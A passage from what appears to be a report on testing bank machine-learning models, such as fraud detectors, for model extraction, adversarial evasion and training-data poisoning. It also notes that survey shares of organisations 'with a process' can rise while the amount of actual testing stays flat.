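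To test for extraction, a tester would have to open an ordinary account, send queries, train a copy of the model on the answers and measure how often the copy agrees with the original. To test for adversarial examples, they would alter fraudulent transactions that the detector catches until it missed some, and count the attempts. To test the protection against poisoning, they would add false labels to a copy of the training data and see whether the team's checks caught them before training. Each test would produce a number that the bank could compare with another vendor's.

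The poisoning test should also happen earlier than the stage the Forum asked about. An assessment just before deployment leaves time to change what the interface returns, but it comes after training, which is too late for the easiest defence against poisoned data. A bank that buys a finished model cannot run this test itself and has to ask the vendor for the results.

The share of organisations with a process can rise while the amount of testing stays the same. For example, if 40 of 100 organisations have a process and two in five of those processes include an attack on the model, 16 organisations test. If 64 have a process the next year but only one in four includes an attack, the number is still 16. The proportions that include an attack are invented, because none of the three surveys reports them. A survey could measure them by asking whether anyone had tried to copy the model before release,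 and how many queries it took.
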